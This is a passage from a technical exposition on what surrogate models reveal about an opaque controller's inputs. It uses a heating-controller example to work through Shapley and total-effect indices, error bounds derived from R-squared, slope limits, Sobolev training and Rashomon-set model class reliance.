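| Permutation importance | 1.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 2.32 |
| Local slope | 0.8 | 0.447 | 0.4 × tank level | 0.4 × price | |
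| Shapley effect | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 |

### Forcing a change and observing one

The table assumes that the inputs are independent. In a real house, high prices and cold weather occur together, so "what happens when the price goes up?" could mean two things. The owner could enter a higher price into the controller and leave every other input unchanged. Or she could compare the output during an hour when the price is high with the output at other times, when the weather will also have been different.

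*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines this choice for Shapley values. Computing a Shapley value involves running the model with only some inputs known, so the rest have to be filled in. The interventional version ("true to the model") draws the missing inputs without regard to the known ones. The observational version ("true to the data") draws them from cases where the known inputs have the given values.

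One study trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional Shapley value was zero. Its observational Shapley value was not zero, because body mass index is correlated with inputs the model used.

Chen and colleagues argue that each version is useful for some purposes. In one experiment they took a model that predicts loan defaults, ranked each applicant's characteristics by Shapley value, and set the top ones to their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, since changing something the model doesn't use can't affect its prediction. In another, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a sparse linear model to it. The observational ranking found more of the 40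 genes, because the model used only some genes from each correlated group and the observational version also gave credit to the others.

The owner's question is about her controller, so she needs the interventional version. The observational one can badly mislead her. Owen and Prieur consider a function that returns x1, where x2 has a correlation of ρ with x1. The unused input x2 gets a Shapley effect of ρ²/2. At a correlation of 0.4 this is 0.08, the same value the price gets in the heating controller, where its effect is real. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that Shapley effects cannot separate interaction from correlation and can credit an input that has no effect.

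T has the opposite weakness, because it can miss an input that the controller uses heavily. If the price followed the weather exactly, the price couldn't vary once the weather was known, so the T for price would be zero however much the controller used it. Bénard and colleagues therefore define a second version of the index, in which the input varies independently of the others.

Forcing a change also has a serious drawback, because it can create states that never occur. Borgonovo and colleagues mention shuffled data sets that contain retired children. In such a state, a neural network extrapolates far from its training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a standing disagreement over this. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, while Aas, Jullum and Løland oppose it for risk management.

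Impossible states sometimes matter, though. A counterexample from Ewald and colleagues can be adapted to heating. Suppose a controller returns the difference between two thermometers that always agree. Its output is zero in every recorded state, so observation alone would suggest that it uses neither thermometer. But forcing one reading up by a degree changes the output by a degree, as would happen if that thermometer broke. It seems best to force only changes that could plausibly happen, including faults, and to report how they were made. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on software for computing importance scores, emphasises that these scores measure reliance under a particular intervention scheme.

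### What each claim demands

People usually want an index so that they can make a statement about the controller. Some of these statements require more than others. The table lists six, starting with the least demanding.

| Claim | What has to hold | In the heating controller |
|---|---|---|
| The input is used | Some pair of states differs only in this input and gets different outputs | True of all four inputs |
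| The input is unused | No such pair exists, so T is 0 | True of none |
| One input matters more than another | It has the larger value on a stated measure, such as T | Temperature error, 0.64, against price, 0.16 |
| Raising the input raises the output | The slope, or the effect of a realistic step, is positive in the stated range | True of temperature error and cold; true of price only with a fuller tank |
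| Two inputs interact | The effect of one depends on the level of the other | True of price and tank level |
| The action switches at a certain value | The outputs on either side of that value are as claimed | Depends on all four inputs |

A single pair of states can prove that an input is used, but failing to find such a pair doesn't strictly prove that the input is unused, however many trials are run. In practice, "unused" has to mean that T is below some small threshold over a stated set of states. That definition could classify the fault alarm as unused and so leave out the most important fact about the controller.

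The relative importance of inputs can change with the measure. If the product of price and tank level had a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.16, price would rank above outdoor temperature on total effect (0.25 to 0.20) but below it on Shapley effects (0.125 to 0.20), and its first-order index would still be zero. The total effect, T, is the natural choice for deciding which sensor can be left out, because it includes everything that would be lost without that sensor.

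A claim about the direction of an input's effect needs to state the range where it holds, such as "with a fuller tank" for the price. A gap between T and S shows that an input interacts with at least one other input but doesn't identify which. Four runs of the controller can identify the other input: one with both inputs at their starting values, one with each input raised alone, and one with both raised. Starting from average values, raising price or tank level alone doesn't change the output, and raising both by one standard deviation adds 0.4 to it. Without an interaction, the joint effect would equal the sum of the separate effects.

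Switching points are the most demanding because they involve actual values. Suppose the weather is average and a pump starts when f exceeds 1. With price and tank level at their averages, the pump starts at a temperature error of 1.25. With price and tank level both one standard deviation higher, it starts at 0.75. The linear surrogate puts the switch at 1.25 in both cases, and no sensitivity index would reveal the mistake.

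### Matching values and matching dependence

A surrogate can resemble its controller in two ways. Value matching means that the two return nearly the same outputs on the tested states, which R-squared and the agreement rate measure. Dependence matching means that they use the same inputs, with similar strength and in the same direction. Most of the claims in the table need dependence matching, but the scores people report measure value matching.

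Panin gives a simple example of two functions with the same sensitivity indices but different values. The inputs x1 and x2 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the functions are x1 and sin(2πx1). Both depend only on x1, so for each function the first-order and total-effect indices are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. But as a surrogate for x1, the sine curve has an R-squared of about −12.8, and it falls over the middle half of the range while x1 rises throughout.

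A surrogate that also gets the directions right can still score badly, because its output may be off by a constant. For example, f + 1 matches every slope of the heating controller but has an R-squared of 0.

So equal dependence does not imply equal values. The more useful question is whether close values imply similar dependence, because the owner can measure R-squared but cannot see the formula. Her surrogate captured 84% of the variance and still missed two inputs, each with a T of 0.16. The remaining question is how large a dependence it could have missed at that score, and Panin also derives bounds for this problem.

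## What a given fit proves about the inputs, and what it leaves open

The owner's surrogate leaves out price and tank level and has an R-squared of 0.84. Those two facts are enough to show that neither input has a total-effect index above 0.16 (1 − 0.84). In her controller, both have an index of exactly 0.16, the highest the score allows. The score also proves that the controller uses the two inputs in the surrogate, but it puts hardly any limit on the slopes.

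### How far an index can be off

Let E be the square root of 1 − R-squared, which is the root mean squared error divided by the standard deviation of the controller's output. For the owner's surrogate, E is √0.16, or 0.4. Let Tf be the controller's total-effect index for some input and Tg the surrogate's index for the same input. Panin proves that, for independent inputs,

|Tf − Tg| ≤ [√(Tf(1 − Tg)) + √(Tg(1 − Tf))] × E.

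The bracket never exceeds 1, so each of the surrogate's indices is off by at most E. The theorem also covers first-order indices and the indices of groups of inputs. It applies to any kind of surrogate and any choice of fitting states, provided that E and the indices use the same distribution of states.

The proof is geometric. Subtract the mean from each function and picture what is left as an arrow. The arrow's length is the standard deviation of the output, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows is the correlation between the two outputs. All functions that don't involve the price lie in a flat floor. The controller's arrow rises from this floor at some angle a, and its height is the part of the output that nobody could predict without the price. Tf is the squared height divided by the squared length, which is sin² a. If the surrogate's arrow rises at an angle b, then Tg is sin²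 b, and a standard identity gives the difference:

sin² a − sin² b = sin(a + b) × sin(a − b).

The first factor is the bracket in the theorem. For the second, let θ be the angle between the two arrows. Turning an arrow by θ can't change its angle to the floor by more than θ, so the second factor is at most sin θ in size. It remains to compare sin θ with E. The tip of the surrogate's arrow lies on a line through the origin, and the distance from the controller's tip to that line is sin θ times the length of the controller's arrow. The two tips are at least that far apart. Since the distance between them is the root mean squared error, apart from any constant offset, sin θ is at most E. (If θ is more than 90 degrees, E is at least 1 and the theorem holds trivially.)

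The angle θ depends only on the correlation r, because sin θ = √(1 − r²). The owner can therefore replace R-squared with the squared correlation in any of these limits on indices, which can only tighten them. But a surrogate and its mirror image have the same indices and the same squared correlation, so a limit on an index never proves anything about direction.

Panin assumes independent inputs, but the argument for the total effect also works for correlated ones, because the squared height is still the variance that remains when every other input is known. The result is less useful for correlated inputs, though, because such an input can have a total effect near zero even if the controller uses it heavily.

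Some published limits are looser. Darges (2026) proves in *Sensitivity-Aware Surrogate Modeling with Random Feature Expansions* that the error in an index is less than four times the root mean squared error divided by the larger of the two standard deviations. For the owner, this limit is 1.6, which excludes nothing because the index lies between 0 and 1. The limit begins to exclude values only when R-squared reaches about 0.94.

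### Inputs the controller must use, and inputs it may use

The theorem becomes much stronger when one of the two indices is zero. If the controller ignores an input, Tf is 0 and the bracket shrinks to √Tg. The inequality becomes Tg ≤ √Tg × E, so Tg is at most E², which equals 1 − R-squared. So if an input's total effect in the surrogate exceeds 1 − R-squared, the controller must use that input. In practice, Panin suggests estimating E² on held-out states and using it as the threshold between inputs that matter at least somewhat and inputs that may not matter at all.

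If the surrogate ignores the input, Tg is 0 and the same steps show that Tf is at most 1 − R-squared. More directly, even the best possible surrogate without the price misses all the variance that depends on the price, which is a share Tf of the total. If a surrogate reaches an R-squared of 0.84 without using the price, Tf for the price is therefore at most 0.16.

| R-squared | Largest possible error in any index (E) | Threshold for proving that an input is used, and largest total effect of an input the surrogate ignores (1 − R-squared) |
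|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The middle column falls slowly as R-squared rises. To know every index to within 0.1, the owner would need an R-squared of 0.99, which a formula short enough to read will seldom reach. According to the last column, an R-squared of 0.80 is enough to prove that the controller uses any input with a total effect above 0.20 in the surrogate, and that any input missing from the surrogate has a total effect of at most 0.20 in the controller.

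If an input has a small but nonzero effect in the surrogate, the limit lies between the two columns. Suppose R-squared is 0.95 and the input's total effect in the surrogate, Tg, is 0.02. A simplified form of the theorem, also from Panin, limits the error to (E + 2√Tg) × E, which is 0.11 here. The controller's index is then at most 0.02 + 0.11 = 0.13.

The owner's surrogate, 0.8 x1 + 0.447 x2, has a variance of 0.84, of which the temperature error contributes 0.64 and the cold outside 0.20. Dividing by 0.84 gives total-effect indices of 0.76 and 0.24. Both are above the threshold of 0.16, so the controller must use both inputs. The owner can prove this without seeing the controller's formula. For price and tank level, she learns only that their indices lie between 0 and 0.16.

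The threshold, 1 − R-squared, is an estimate. With 2,000 independent held-out states and normally distributed inputs, the measured value would usually fall within about 0.02 of the true value of 0.16. The index of 0.24 for the cold outside exceeds the threshold by more than this error, but an index of 0.17 would not.

So far the owner can't be sure of her ranking. Working out the full range of angles in the theorem puts the controller's index between 0.37 and 0.99 for the temperature error and between 0.01 and 0.63 for the cold outside. These ranges overlap. The theorem doesn't allow narrower ones, because there are functions that reach its limits. Panin gives an example which, for standardised inputs, amounts to

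f = 0.5 x1 + 0.866 x2 and g = 0.75 x1 + 0.433 x2.

g has an R-squared of 0.75 as a surrogate for f, so E is 0.5. The indices for x1 and x2 are 0.25 and 0.75 in the controller, but 0.75 and 0.25 in the surrogate. The surrogate has the right inputs and directions but reverses the inputs' ranking.

In other cases the limit is far larger than the actual error. Adding a large constant to a surrogate raises E without changing any index, and Panin uses this to construct pairs of functions whose actual error is any chosen fraction of the limit. He also tested the limits with polynomial surrogates of two standard functions from sensitivity analysis. Most of the limits overestimated the errors, particularly for large samples, but they were much more accurate for indices at or near zero, which are the ones that matter for deciding whether a controller uses an input at all.

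A common alternative is the bootstrap, which refits the surrogate on many random resamples of the same data to see how much its indices vary. In Panin's experiments, this could overstate the error with few data and understate it with many. Understating it is more dangerous for the owner. Resampling measures how stable a surrogate is, not how close it is to the controller. If the owner refitted her linear model on resamples of a million states, the price coefficient would come out near zero every time, and the bootstrap would show almost no uncertainty about an index that is wrong by 0.16.

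Recording more states wouldn't help her either. Panin found that when the number of terms in the surrogate is fixed, the indices stop improving beyond some sample size. A weighted sum of the four inputs can't represent the product of price and tank level, however many states she records.

When the original model takes little compute to run, researchers can compute the sensitivity indices of both models and compare them. *A sampling method based on highest density regions* (2025) scores surrogates this way, by the relative error in their total-effect indices. Part of that error is noise from estimating the indices on random samples, which the paper treats separately from the surrogate's own error. The score directly measures how closely the surrogate's dependence on its inputs matches the controller's, but computing it requires the controller's own indices, which make the surrogate's unnecessary.

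All these limits concern shares of the variance, and an input that rarely affects the controller's output can account for very little of it. A surrogate that ignores a rare fault alarm could still have an R-squared of 0.99, so an owner who cares about alarms would get little reassurance from knowing that the alarm's share is at most 0.01.

### Narrower ranges for a linear surrogate

Panin's theorem holds for every kind of surrogate, but the owner can get a stronger result by using what she knows about hers. She fitted a linear model by least squares, and the inputs are independent. The residual from least squares is uncorrelated with every input, since otherwise changing a coefficient would reduce the error.

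Consider the part of the controller's output that involves x1. It consists of the linear term, b1 x1, and whatever part of the residual involves x1. These two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The variance of the first part is known. The second has a variance of at least zero and at most that of the whole residual, which is 1 − R-squared as a share of the output's variance. Hence

c1 ≤ T1 ≤ c1 + (1 − R-squared), where c1 = b1² × (variance of x1) / (variance of f),

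and likewise for the other inputs. For the heating controller, this gives:

| Input | Range from the general theorem | Range for a least-squares linear surrogate | True total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature error | 0.37 to 0.99 | 0.64 to 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Cold outside | 0.01 to 0.63 | 0.20 to 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Price | 0 to 0.16 | 0 to 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Tank level | 0 to 0.16 | 0 to 0.16 | 0.16 |

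Only the ranges for price and tank level still overlap. The owner has proved that the temperature error matters more than the cold outside, and that the cold outside matters more than either missing input. In general, the ranking of two inputs is safe if their values of c differ by more than 1 − R-squared. With an R-squared of 0.5, an input with a c of 0.4 could still rank below one with a c of 0.1.

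The ranges can't be narrower without more information, because very different controllers can produce the same surrogate and score. If the inputs are normally distributed, the owner could replace the term 0.4 x3 x4 with 0.283 (x1² − 1), which has the same variance, 0.16, and is also uncorrelated with every input. Least squares would again give 0.8 x1 + 0.447 x2, with an R-squared of 0.84. But this second controller ignores price and tank level, and its temperature error has a total effect of 0.80.

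To distinguish them, the owner has to look for structure in the residual. The lower limit of each range comes from the correlation between the output and the input, and she can raise it by adding correlations with other functions. *Sensitivity Analysis and Generalized Chaos Expansions. Lower Bounds for Sobol indices* (2019) develops such limits and notes that functions of one input alone can miss part of its total effect. She has to think of trying the product x3 x4, but including it raises the lower limit for price and tank level from 0 to 0.16. That equals the upper limit, so the index is known exactly.

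The calculation depends on both assumptions. Fitting methods that deliberately shrink the coefficients leave a residual that still correlates with the inputs. Decision trees don't generally remove this correlation either, so for them the owner has to go back to Panin's theorem. If the inputs correlate with each other, the variance of a linear term is no longer the contribution of one input.

### When the actions are discrete

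A similar limit applies to the agreement rate. Suppose the surrogate and the controller disagree in a share d of states. We pick a random state and redraw one input from its distribution given the other inputs, which stay fixed. The new state then has the same distribution as the original.

Sometimes the redraw changes the controller's action but not the surrogate's. The two must then disagree in at least one of the two states, the old or the new. Each of these is a state of disagreement with probability d, so this happens in at most a share 2d of redraws. The same goes for redraws that change only the surrogate's action. Therefore

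|rate at which redraws change the controller's action − rate at which they change the surrogate's| ≤ 2d.

If the surrogate ignores an input, redrawing that input changes the controller's action at most a fraction 2d of the time. The controller must use any input whose redrawing changes the surrogate's action more often than that. Both results hold even if the inputs are not independent.

Both surrogates of the battery controller agreed with it 90% of the time, so 2d is 20% for both. The surrogate that always predicted idle proves only that no input changes the controller's action in more than 20% of redraws. The other surrogate charged in 16% of states. If that surrogate looks only at the price, redrawing the price changes its action in 2 × 0.16 × 0.84, or about 27%, of redraws. This exceeds 2d by about 7 percentage points, so the controller must use the price, and redrawing the price must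 change the controller's action at least about 7% of the time.

For the vehicle whose surrogate never braked, 98% agreement means that redrawing the obstacle sensor can change the controller's action at most 4% of the time. A real dependence can come close to that limit. If there is an obstacle in 2% of states, independently of everything else, and the controller brakes exactly then, redrawing the sensor changes its action 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.9%, of the time. The high agreement rate therefore doesn't rule out the dependence that matters most, which is braking for obstacles.

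At the agreement rates researchers typically report, the limit is loose. Craven and Shavlik's trees for heart disease agreed with their network on 94.1% of examples, so redrawing an attribute that a tree never tests could still change the network's answer nearly 12% of the time. The limit is 44% for the decision tree that agreed with a moon-landing controller in 78.0% of states. It is 91% for the Road Runner tree, which had 54.7% agreement, so that fit rules out almost nothing.

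### Why a good fit says little about slopes

Suppose a controller has one input x, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the owner's surrogate is g = x. The controller is actually

f = x + 0.1 sin(100 x).

The added wave has a variance of about 0.005, so R-squared is about 0.995, higher than any value in the table above. The surrogate's slope is 1 everywhere, but the controller's slope is 1 + 10 cos(100 x), which runs from −9 to 11. In the roughly 47% of states where the controller's slope is negative, a tiny increase in the input lowers the controller's output but raises the surrogate's.

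The surrogate gives the right direction again over larger steps. The wave changes the output by at most 0.2 between any two states, so raising x by more than 0.2 always raises the output. This is another reason to state directions for steps of realistic size.

Even a perfect match on the recorded states wouldn't show that the surrogate has the same slopes as the controller. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) proves that a neural network can match a function's values at any finite set of states while having any slopes at those states. This is possible because nothing constrains the network between the recorded states.

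If the inputs are independent and a linear surrogate is fitted by least squares, each coefficient is a weighted average of the controller's slopes for that input, whatever the R-squared. The weights are never negative and are largest near the input's mean. The coefficient of 0.8 for the temperature error therefore proves that a warmer target or a colder room raises the heating in this weighted average, and so in at least some states. The zero coefficient for the price proves only that any positive and negative slopes cancel in that average.

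Claims about the slope in a particular state need some guarantee that the controller doesn't wiggle. A limit on curvature, meaning how fast the slope itself can change, provides one. Suppose the residual is never larger than ε in size and its slope changes by at most M per unit of input. If the residual's slope is s at some state, it keeps the same sign for a distance of at least s/M on either side, and over that whole stretch the residual changes by at least s²/M. The total change can't exceed 2ε, so

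s ≤ √(2εM).

(The limit is weaker near the edge of the input's range, where there isn't enough room on both sides.) With an ε of 0.1 and an M of 1, the surrogate's slope is off by at most 0.45. If the surrogate's slope is 1, the controller's slope must therefore be between 0.55 and 1.45, so it is positive. In the wave example, M is 1,000 and the limit is 14, well above the actual error of 10.

R-squared provides neither of the two numbers, because it is an average that doesn't limit the residual in any single state, and it contains no information about curvature. Many neural networks are made of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, where the slope jumps, so no finite M exists for them. Someone can use the formula if they know the controller is smooth, either from how its designers built it or from running it on a fine grid of inputs. Without that knowledge, they shouldn't read slopes off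 a surrogate.

An ordinary decision tree's slopes are useless even when the fit is excellent, because its output is constant within each leaf and jumps at the boundaries. Suppose the controller's output is f = x, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a tree divides the range into k equal leaves. The tree's R-squared is 1 − 1/k², which is 0.99 for ten leaves and 0.9999 for a hundred. Its slope is zero inside every leaf, while the controller's is 1. The leaf values still rise from left to right and so show the direction of the effect, which means a tree can support claims about how the output changes over input steps wider than its leaves.

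Slopes are more useful for ruling out a large effect, because an input whose slopes are small everywhere must have a small total effect. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) uses an upper limit on the total effect to screen inputs with little computation. The limit is a constant times the mean squared slope, divided by the output's variance. For normally distributed inputs with a variance of 1, the constant is 1. The price in the heating controller has a mean squared slope of 0.16, so its total effect is at most 0.16, which happens to be its exact value. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) obtains tighter upper and lower limits by giving some states more weight than others.

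The converse is false, because an input with a small total effect can still have a large mean squared slope. If the wave in the earlier example came from a second input, giving f = x1 + 0.1 sin(100 x2), that input would have a total effect of 0.005 and a mean squared slope of 50. It would contribute negligibly to the output's variance, but a tiny error in its sensor would change the output noticeably.

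### Fitting the slopes as well

If slopes matter, one obvious remedy is to fit them. This is the idea behind Sobolev training, which Czarnecki and colleagues introduced in 2017 and named after a type of mathematical space in which two functions are close only if their derivatives are close too. Ordinary training minimises the error in the outputs. Sobolev training adds the error in the derivatives:

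loss = mean of [f(s) − g(s)]² + mean of |slopes of f at s − slopes of g at s|².

When f is a neural network, software can compute its slopes exactly. A controller has a slope for each pair of input and output, so one with many outputs can require a lot of computation. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore also propose a method that needs less computation by comparing the slopes of a random combination of outputs at each step.

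They tested the method on seven standard test functions with two inputs. On six, it gave much lower errors in the outputs, often by orders of magnitude. The exception was Ackley's function, whose surface is covered in small bumps. With few data points, the slopes at those points were a poor guide to the slopes in between, so matching them made the errors larger. The wave example would cause the same difficulty.

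Czarnecki and colleagues also copied controllers for the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders into smaller networks, using up to 100,000 recorded states. On held-out episodes, copies trained on the controller's slopes as well as its outputs chose its action more often, and had a lower KL divergence from it, than copies trained on outputs alone. The difference was small for Pong, which they attribute to good play in Pong being rather degenerate. The comparison covered only outputs, so it shows that training on slopes helps a copy match the controller's outputs, but not how well the copy's slopes match on new states, which an explanation would need.

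Ordinary distillation still ignores slopes because it matches two networks only in their outputs on the training samples, as *Improved knowledge distillation by utilizing backward pass knowledge in neural networks* (2023) points out. The paper adds that Sobolev training, which also matches derivatives, can take a very large amount of computation for language models even in its less demanding version, because their outputs cover a large vocabulary. *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* (2020) reports experiments that fit functions and their derivatives together, although the networks' parameters kept growing as the fit improved.

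For a surrogate that people can read, the main benefit of fitting slopes may be diagnostic. Fitting the heating controller's slopes wouldn't improve the owner's linear model, because the average slopes are 0.8, 0.447, 0 and 0, the same as the coefficients she already has. R-squared shows only that the model misses 16% of the variance. But the slope errors would also show that the missing part involves price and tank level, because their mean squares are 0.16 for each of those inputs and 0 for the temperature error and the cold outside.

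### Limits that hold in every state

Panin's theorem needs only the average error, which is easy to measure. An older approach starts from a limit, ε(s), on how far the surrogate's output can be from the original's in each state s. *Confidence intervals for sensitivity indices using reduced-basis metamodels* (Janon, Nodet and Prieur, 2011) obtains such limits for simulations based on differential equations. Its surrogate solves a much smaller version of the same equations, and a guaranteed error limit can be computed from the equations for every output.

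To estimate a first-order index, Janon and colleagues run the surrogate on pairs of states that share the value of one input and differ in all the others. The more strongly the two outputs are correlated across pairs, the more of the output's variation that input determines by itself. The estimate is the slope of a straight line fitted to the pairs of outputs. The original model's outputs are unknown but can't be further than ε(s) from the surrogate's, so Janon and colleagues can calculate lower and upper limits on the estimate that the original would have given. They then bootstrap both limits to account for the random choice of states. The bootstrap doesn't have to account for the difference between the two models, because the limits already do.

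*Certified Metamodels for Sensitivity Indices Estimation* (Janon, Nodet and Prieur, 2018) works through an example with two inputs, the viscosity of a fluid and a number that sets its initial state. With 22,000 pairs of states, the intervals for the sensitivity indices were 0.067 to 0.094 for the viscosity and 0.915 to 0.927 for the initial state. In the earlier paper, a run of more than 14 hours on the original model had put the indices at about 0.082 and 0.918, inside both intervals. The surrogate took 59 seconds, and the original needed 294 seconds to reach the same precision.

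These intervals are far narrower than any the owner could get from an R-squared of 0.84, partly because the surrogate was far more accurate. She couldn't use the method as it stands, because her controller is a neural network rather than a known equation, and a linear model fitted to its outputs guarantees nothing about untested states. Panin similarly objects that only certain kinds of surrogate provide a limit for every state, and that for one of the best known, the Gaussian process, the limit holds only with some probability.

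A limit on the surrogate's worst-case error, where one exists, supports claims that an average error cannot. If the surrogate is never off by more than ε, its prediction of how much the output changes when one input changes is never off by more than 2ε. If such a surrogate ignores the alarm, then the alarm never changes the controller's output by more than 2ε, however rarely the alarm goes off. Likewise, if the surrogate's output rises by more than 2ε when the room gets two degrees colder, the controller's output must rise as well.

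## Different surrogates that fit equally well

Everything the owner has proved so far came from one surrogate and its score, but she could have fitted many others. When two inputs rise and fall together, a surrogate can use one in place of the other and lose little R-squared. Anyone who infers the controller's inputs from that surrogate will then pick the wrong one.

### Two sensors that nearly agree

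Suppose a room has two temperature sensors, A and B. Each reading has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The controller reads only A and outputs f = A. Before fitting a surrogate, the owner drops one input from each closely correlated pair, which is common practice. She happens to drop A. Least squares then gives the surrogate g = 0.95 B.

The mean squared error is 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975, so R-squared is 0.90. That is higher than the 0.84 of her heating surrogate, even though the formula's only input is one the controller never reads.

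If the owner shuffles B among the recorded states and runs the surrogate again, its error against the controller's outputs rises by a factor of 19.5, from 0.0975 to 1.90, which makes B look all-important. The figure is correct for the surrogate, but shuffling B in the controller would not change the controller's outputs.

The rule for proving that a controller uses an input, which requires a total effect above 1 − R-squared in the surrogate, is more reliable here. When A is known, B still has a variance of 0.0975, so its total effect in the surrogate is 0.0975. This equals 1 − R-squared, so B correctly fails the test. For any correlation ρ between A and B, B's total effect and 1 − R-squared both equal 1 − ρ², so any lower threshold would sometimes pass an input that the controller ignores. On real data, sampling error could push B slightly over the threshold, so the owner should require a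 margin above it.

The rule is so cautious that it can seldom certify anything when inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose another controller uses both sensors equally, and so does its surrogate. Each sensor then has a total effect of only (1 − ρ)/2, because the other sensor supplies most of the same information.

| Correlation between sensors | R-squared of a surrogate with only the wrong sensor | R-squared needed to prove use of either sensor when the surrogate weighs both equally |
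|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.975 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.995 |

Another common check is to refit the surrogate without an input and measure how much worse it fits. For the controller that reads only A, a surrogate with both sensors has an R-squared of 1, and one refitted without A has an R-squared of 0.90. A accounts for all of the controller's behaviour, but the owner might conclude from this drop that it accounts for only a tenth. Fisher and colleagues call the change in fit algorithm reliance, and point out that it compares two different models and so doesn't measure how much either one relies on the input.

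They also propose a conditional version of their reliance ratio, which works much better here. The owner shuffles B only among states with the same value of A, rather than among all states. The surrogate's error stays at 0.0975 and the ratio is 1, meaning no reliance. If the controller doesn't use B, the ratio is 1 for any surrogate, because the other inputs fix the controller's output and shuffling B among states that share those inputs leaves the surrogate's average error unchanged. A ratio other than 1 therefore proves that the controller uses B, whatever the R-squared. If a surrogate and a controller both weight the two sensors equally, and the surrogate captures 81% of the controller's variance, the conditional ratio for B is about 1.2. The threshold rule would have needed an R-squared of 0.975 to show that this controller uses B.

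Shuffling B among states that match on every other input is difficult when the inputs are continuous, because such states are rare. Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting B from the other inputs and shuffling only the prediction errors. This is valid if the errors have the same distribution whatever the values of the other inputs. If they don't, the ratio can differ from 1 for that reason alone. The controller's owner can more simply change B by itself and run the controller again.

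### Many models with nearly the same fit

The statistician Leo Breiman described the general problem in his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best linear equation with five of them. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and many of the resulting equations usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. Each equation suggests a different set of important variables. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently.

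One of his suggestions was to combine many good models into one, which may also predict better than any of them alone. Fisher and colleagues reply that the same problem may recur, since many different combinations may also fit equally well.

A single equation can also fit equally well with different coefficients. In 2008, Waller used the name "fungible weights" for sets of regression coefficients that all give the same R-squared, slightly below the best one, and whose predictions all correlate equally with those of the best-fitting set. With three or more inputs, there are infinitely many such sets.

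The example of the two sensors shows how much surrogates with similar fits can differ. Suppose the controller's output is now 0.9 A plus a part with a variance of 0.19 that depends on other inputs, is independent of both sensors and can't be captured by the surrogate. The best linear surrogate of A and B has coefficients of 0.9 and 0, with an R-squared of 0.81. Moving an amount t from A's coefficient to B's lowers R-squared by 2t²(1 − ρ), or 0.1t². If the sensors were independent, the same change would lower R-squared by 20 times as much. Among all linear surrogates with an R-squared of at least 0.79, the coefficient of B therefore ranges from −0.45 to 0.45, and that of A from 0.45 to 1.35. The owner could hardly use a difference of 0.02 in R-squared to justify a claim about the direction of B's effect.

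A small coefficient can change sign between surrogates that fit almost equally well, even if the inputs are not strongly correlated. Take three inputs with correlations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 among themselves, and of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 with the output. The best linear fit has an R-squared of 0.42 and gives the first input a coefficient of 0.07. Some sets of coefficients with an R-squared of 0.41 make that coefficient negative.

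The best-fitting coefficients are the right ones only if the surrogate has the right form. A surrogate that leaves out part of the controller can fit better with wrong coefficients than with right ones, so coefficients that fit worse than the best ones are also worth considering. Suppose four inputs all have correlations of 0.4 with one another and with the output. Their best coefficients are 0.18 each. If the surrogate leaves out the fourth input, least squares raises the other three coefficients to 0.22 to compensate, and R-squared is 0.267. Keeping them at the correct 0.18 would give an R-squared of 0.258.

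More data doesn't narrow the spread of fungible weights, because the spread depends on the correlations and not on sample size. A coefficient can have a tiny confidence interval and still be able to change sign with almost no loss of fit.

### The range of reliance over all good surrogates

If many surrogates fit about equally well, the owner can report the range of an input's importance across all of them. Fisher and colleagues call this range model class reliance. To find it, the owner chooses a class of models, such as all linear models, along with a reference model and a tolerance. She then keeps every model in the class whose error is at most the reference model's error plus the tolerance, a collection they call the Rashomon set. Model class reliance is the lowest and highest values of their reliance ratio for the input within that set.

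If the low end is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the input. If the high end is close to 1, none of them relies on it much. For the controller with output 0.9 A plus an unreachable part, the ranges over all linear surrogates of A and B are:

| Lowest R-squared allowed | Reliance on A | Reliance on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 (best surrogate only) | 9.5 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 4.5 to 15.6 | 0.98 to 1.9 |
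| 0.79 | 3.0 to 18.0 | 0.95 to 2.8 |
| 0.76 | 1.4 to 22 | 0.90 to 5.0 |

A ratio just under 1 means that shuffling B slightly improves the surrogate, because B's coefficient has a sign that worsens the fit. With a cutoff at an R-squared of 0.79, the ranges for A and B don't overlap, and A clearly matters more. Lowering the cutoff to 0.76 makes the ranges overlap and admits a surrogate with coefficients of 0.19 for A and 0.71 for B, which reverses the ranking. The answer therefore depends on the tolerance, and the method includes no rule for choosing it.

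To find the ends of a range, the owner doesn't have to try every surrogate. Write e for a surrogate's ordinary error, s for its error after the shuffle, and L for the largest error allowed. She picks a weight w and finds the surrogate with the smallest value of w × e + s. Call that value m. Every surrogate in the class then has s ≥ m − w × e. Dividing by e, which is at most L, gives

s/e ≥ m/L − w,

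as long as m isn't negative. This is a lower limit on the reliance of every good surrogate at once. Smaller weights give better limits until the surrogate that attains the minimum has an error above L, so a binary search quickly finds the best weight. A second search, with negative weights, gives the upper end. For linear models each step is a quadratic problem that standard methods can solve. For neural networks, Fisher and colleagues leave the computation as an open problem.

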